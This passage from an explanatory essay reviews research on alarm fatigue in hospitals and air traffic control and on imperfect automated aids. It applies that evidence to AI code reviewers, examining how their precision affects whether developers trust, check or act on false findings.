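Hospitals therefore also count how many alarms are actionable, meaning that staff need to step in to prevent or counteract a decline in the patient's condition. Fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms are actionable, according to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*. The share was far lower in a children's hospital where researchers filmed 551 hours of care. They recorded 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable, or one in 235. Nurses took a median of 10.4 minutes to respond, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors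 impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*.

Nurses who respond slowly to alarms that almost never require action may be using their time sensibly. *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015), a small, exploratory pilot study, found that nurses responded more slowly to a patient whose monitor had recently produced more non-actionable alarms. Alarm fatigue could explain this, but a nurse who has just found a loose sensor also has good reason not to hurry back. The study couldn't separate the two explanations.

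People may stop noticing alarms altogether. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

In the unit for newborns described in *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, about 63% of the oxygen alarms were low-priority and ended without anyone silencing them. A short delay before the alarm sounds would remove many of these, though the records didn't show whether a nurse had stepped in. Drew and colleagues recommend such delays, along with alarm limits set for each patient. But Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018) point out in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* that nurses may not adjust the limits because they are busy and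 already suffer from alarm fatigue.

Training has had a modest effect. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses dealt effectively with 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual and 46.9% afterwards. They still silenced, delayed or ignored more than half. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may explain some of the improvement.

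### When an aid is worse than none

Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled 16 studies of people doing a task with an imperfect automated aid to estimate how reliable the aid must be for people to do better with it than without it. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) redid the analysis more rigorously for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Using 12 studies, they estimated that an aid has to be right at least 65% of the time to help, which is close to the earlier figure. This threshold is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%.

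Reliability here means accuracy, so the threshold is easy to misuse. The noisy reviewer in the first section was right about 94.9% of the functions it examined, so it easily passes the 65% threshold, although most of its findings were false. Apart from the 9,405 sound functions it left alone, it was right in only 80 of 595 cases, or 13%. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with a tool that predicts when aircraft will come too close. The tool passed if they counted every time it was correctly silent, and failed if they counted none. They found no statistically reliable link between an aid's precision and whether it helped, so these experiments don't provide a minimum precision for a code reviewer.

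According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people may keep depending on an alerting aid whose reliability is below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it.

People can check an alarm instead of simply obeying or ignoring it. Schuler combined 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once, with an automated aid for one of them. When the aid's precision was ten percentage points lower, people were about seven points less likely to obey an alarm without checking it and about five points more likely to check it. The figure for checking comes from only three studies, but it suggests that low precision makes people more careful as well as more dismissive, at least when they can check.

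People also judge an alarm better if they know how often it is right, and the format matters. In an experiment Schuler describes, 48 doctors interpreted positive test results correctly in 10% of cases when they received probabilities and in 46% when they received the same information as counts of people. A review tool could likewise show its users that six of its last seven warnings of a certain kind were false.

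### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts warning controllers that two aircraft were about to come too close. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts showed no sign of ignoring true ones or responding to them later.

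One reason is that controllers watch the aircraft themselves and had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert went off. The alert is then a second check on something they can already see. A nurse in another room hears only the alarm and has to walk to the bed to find out whether it was true.

The alerts were also far more precise than hospital alarms. More than half were genuine, compared with fewer than one in 200 at the children's hospital. The study therefore can't show how controllers would behave if 90% of alerts were false. According to a companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, it also covered only five centres, which is too few to detect a small effect with much confidence.

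When a conflict was hard to picture and judge for themselves, controllers depended more on the system to warn them but were less likely to act when it did. This supports the first explanation.

### Fixing what was not broken

A developer who believes a false comment may change sound code and break it, though people usually assume that false comments only waste programmers' time. iabervon (2026), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, pointed out this risk in *False positive identification rate*, part of an April 2026 discussion of Sashiko, the AI reviewer for kernel patches. Sashiko's test on known bugs can't detect this damage. If the reviewer led developers to add twice as many bugs as it caught, the code would get worse.

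Whether that could happen depends on precision. If authors fix every real bug the reviewer finds, it does more harm than good only when the share of false comments that lead to a new bug exceeds

precision / (1 − precision)

| Precision | Share of false comments that must add a bug to cancel the benefit |
|---|---|
| 80% | impossible |
| 50% | 100% |
| 36% | 56% |
| 13.9% | 16% |
| 5% | 5% |

The 36% is from the earlier invented example of a kernel reviewer. If authors fix only half the real bugs, the share of false comments that must add a bug before the reviewer does net harm is also halved. Suppose authors act on 40% of false comments and one such change in ten adds a bug, so that 4% of false comments add a bug. The reviewer then does net harm only if its precision is below about 4%, or about 7% if authors fix half the real bugs. So iabervon's scenario is unlikely for a reasonably precise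 reviewer. But the formula treats all bugs as equal, and a mistake in working kernel code could do more damage than several small bugs the reviewer caught.

Another LWN reader, Paf, replied that the worry was overblown. In Paf's experience, Sashiko had never been wrong when it firmly called something a bug, and its poorer comments were usually tentative. Paf's experience is useful for judging Sashiko's precision, but it isn't good evidence against iabervon's point, because someone convinced by a false comment wouldn't remember it as false.

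People sometimes abandon a correct judgment because a machine's output contradicts it. Friedman and colleagues found that clinicians using a computerised diagnostic aid dropped a correct decision in favour of its wrong advice in 6% of cases. OpenAI found that trainers wrongly marked down answers after reading about an invented bug.

Better precision reduces the number of false findings but makes people more willing to believe those that remain. In an experiment on visual search, participants received cues to a target's location, and for one group 17% of the cues were wrong. The kind of cue that helped most was also the one people were most likely to follow without checking. Suppose, as a rough model, that the share of findings people accept without checking equals the tool's precision. Out of 100 findings, they would accept 9 false ones at 10% precision, 25 at 50% and 9 again at 90%. On this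 assumption, a tool with about 50% precision misleads people most often, because about half its findings are false and people accept about half of those.

### From warning lights to written arguments

The experience of Coverity and Google is the best guide to how people will treat AI findings, because their tools also gave programmers written warnings about code. The exact limits of 30% and 10% are less certain to apply. A conventional warning includes the name of the rule that produced it, so programmers can learn which rules to skip, and Google can switch off a noisy analyser. To do the same with a language model, a team would have to sort the model's comments by type and record how often each type was right.

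Results from monitors and laboratory tasks apply less well here, mainly because those alarms are quicker to check. A nurse at the bedside can see that the patient is brushing their teeth, and a controller can look at the radar screen. Checking a warning at Tencent or a report to curl took far longer. Long checks make people more likely to accept or dismiss a finding without checking it, so both failures should be more common than in the experiments.

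Unlike a beep, an AI finding also comes with an argument. A reader who checks the finding by following that argument may repeat its mistake, as the ten agents did with the false OpenSSL flaw. But a clear explanation could get some true findings accepted, as Google's rewritten message did. Fluent explanations should therefore make people dismiss fewer true findings and believe more false ones, so they are riskier in a tool with low precision.

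Alarm fatigue also differs between nurses and programmers, because a nurse who ignores an alarm may miss the only chance to act, while a programmer can leave a finding open for months. *How Do Developers Act on Static Analysis Alerts?* reports that developers typically acted on 37% of Coverity's alerts and took a median of 96 days to fix those, although the typical fix changed only four lines. If the alert points to a security flaw, an attacker could find the flaw during that delay.
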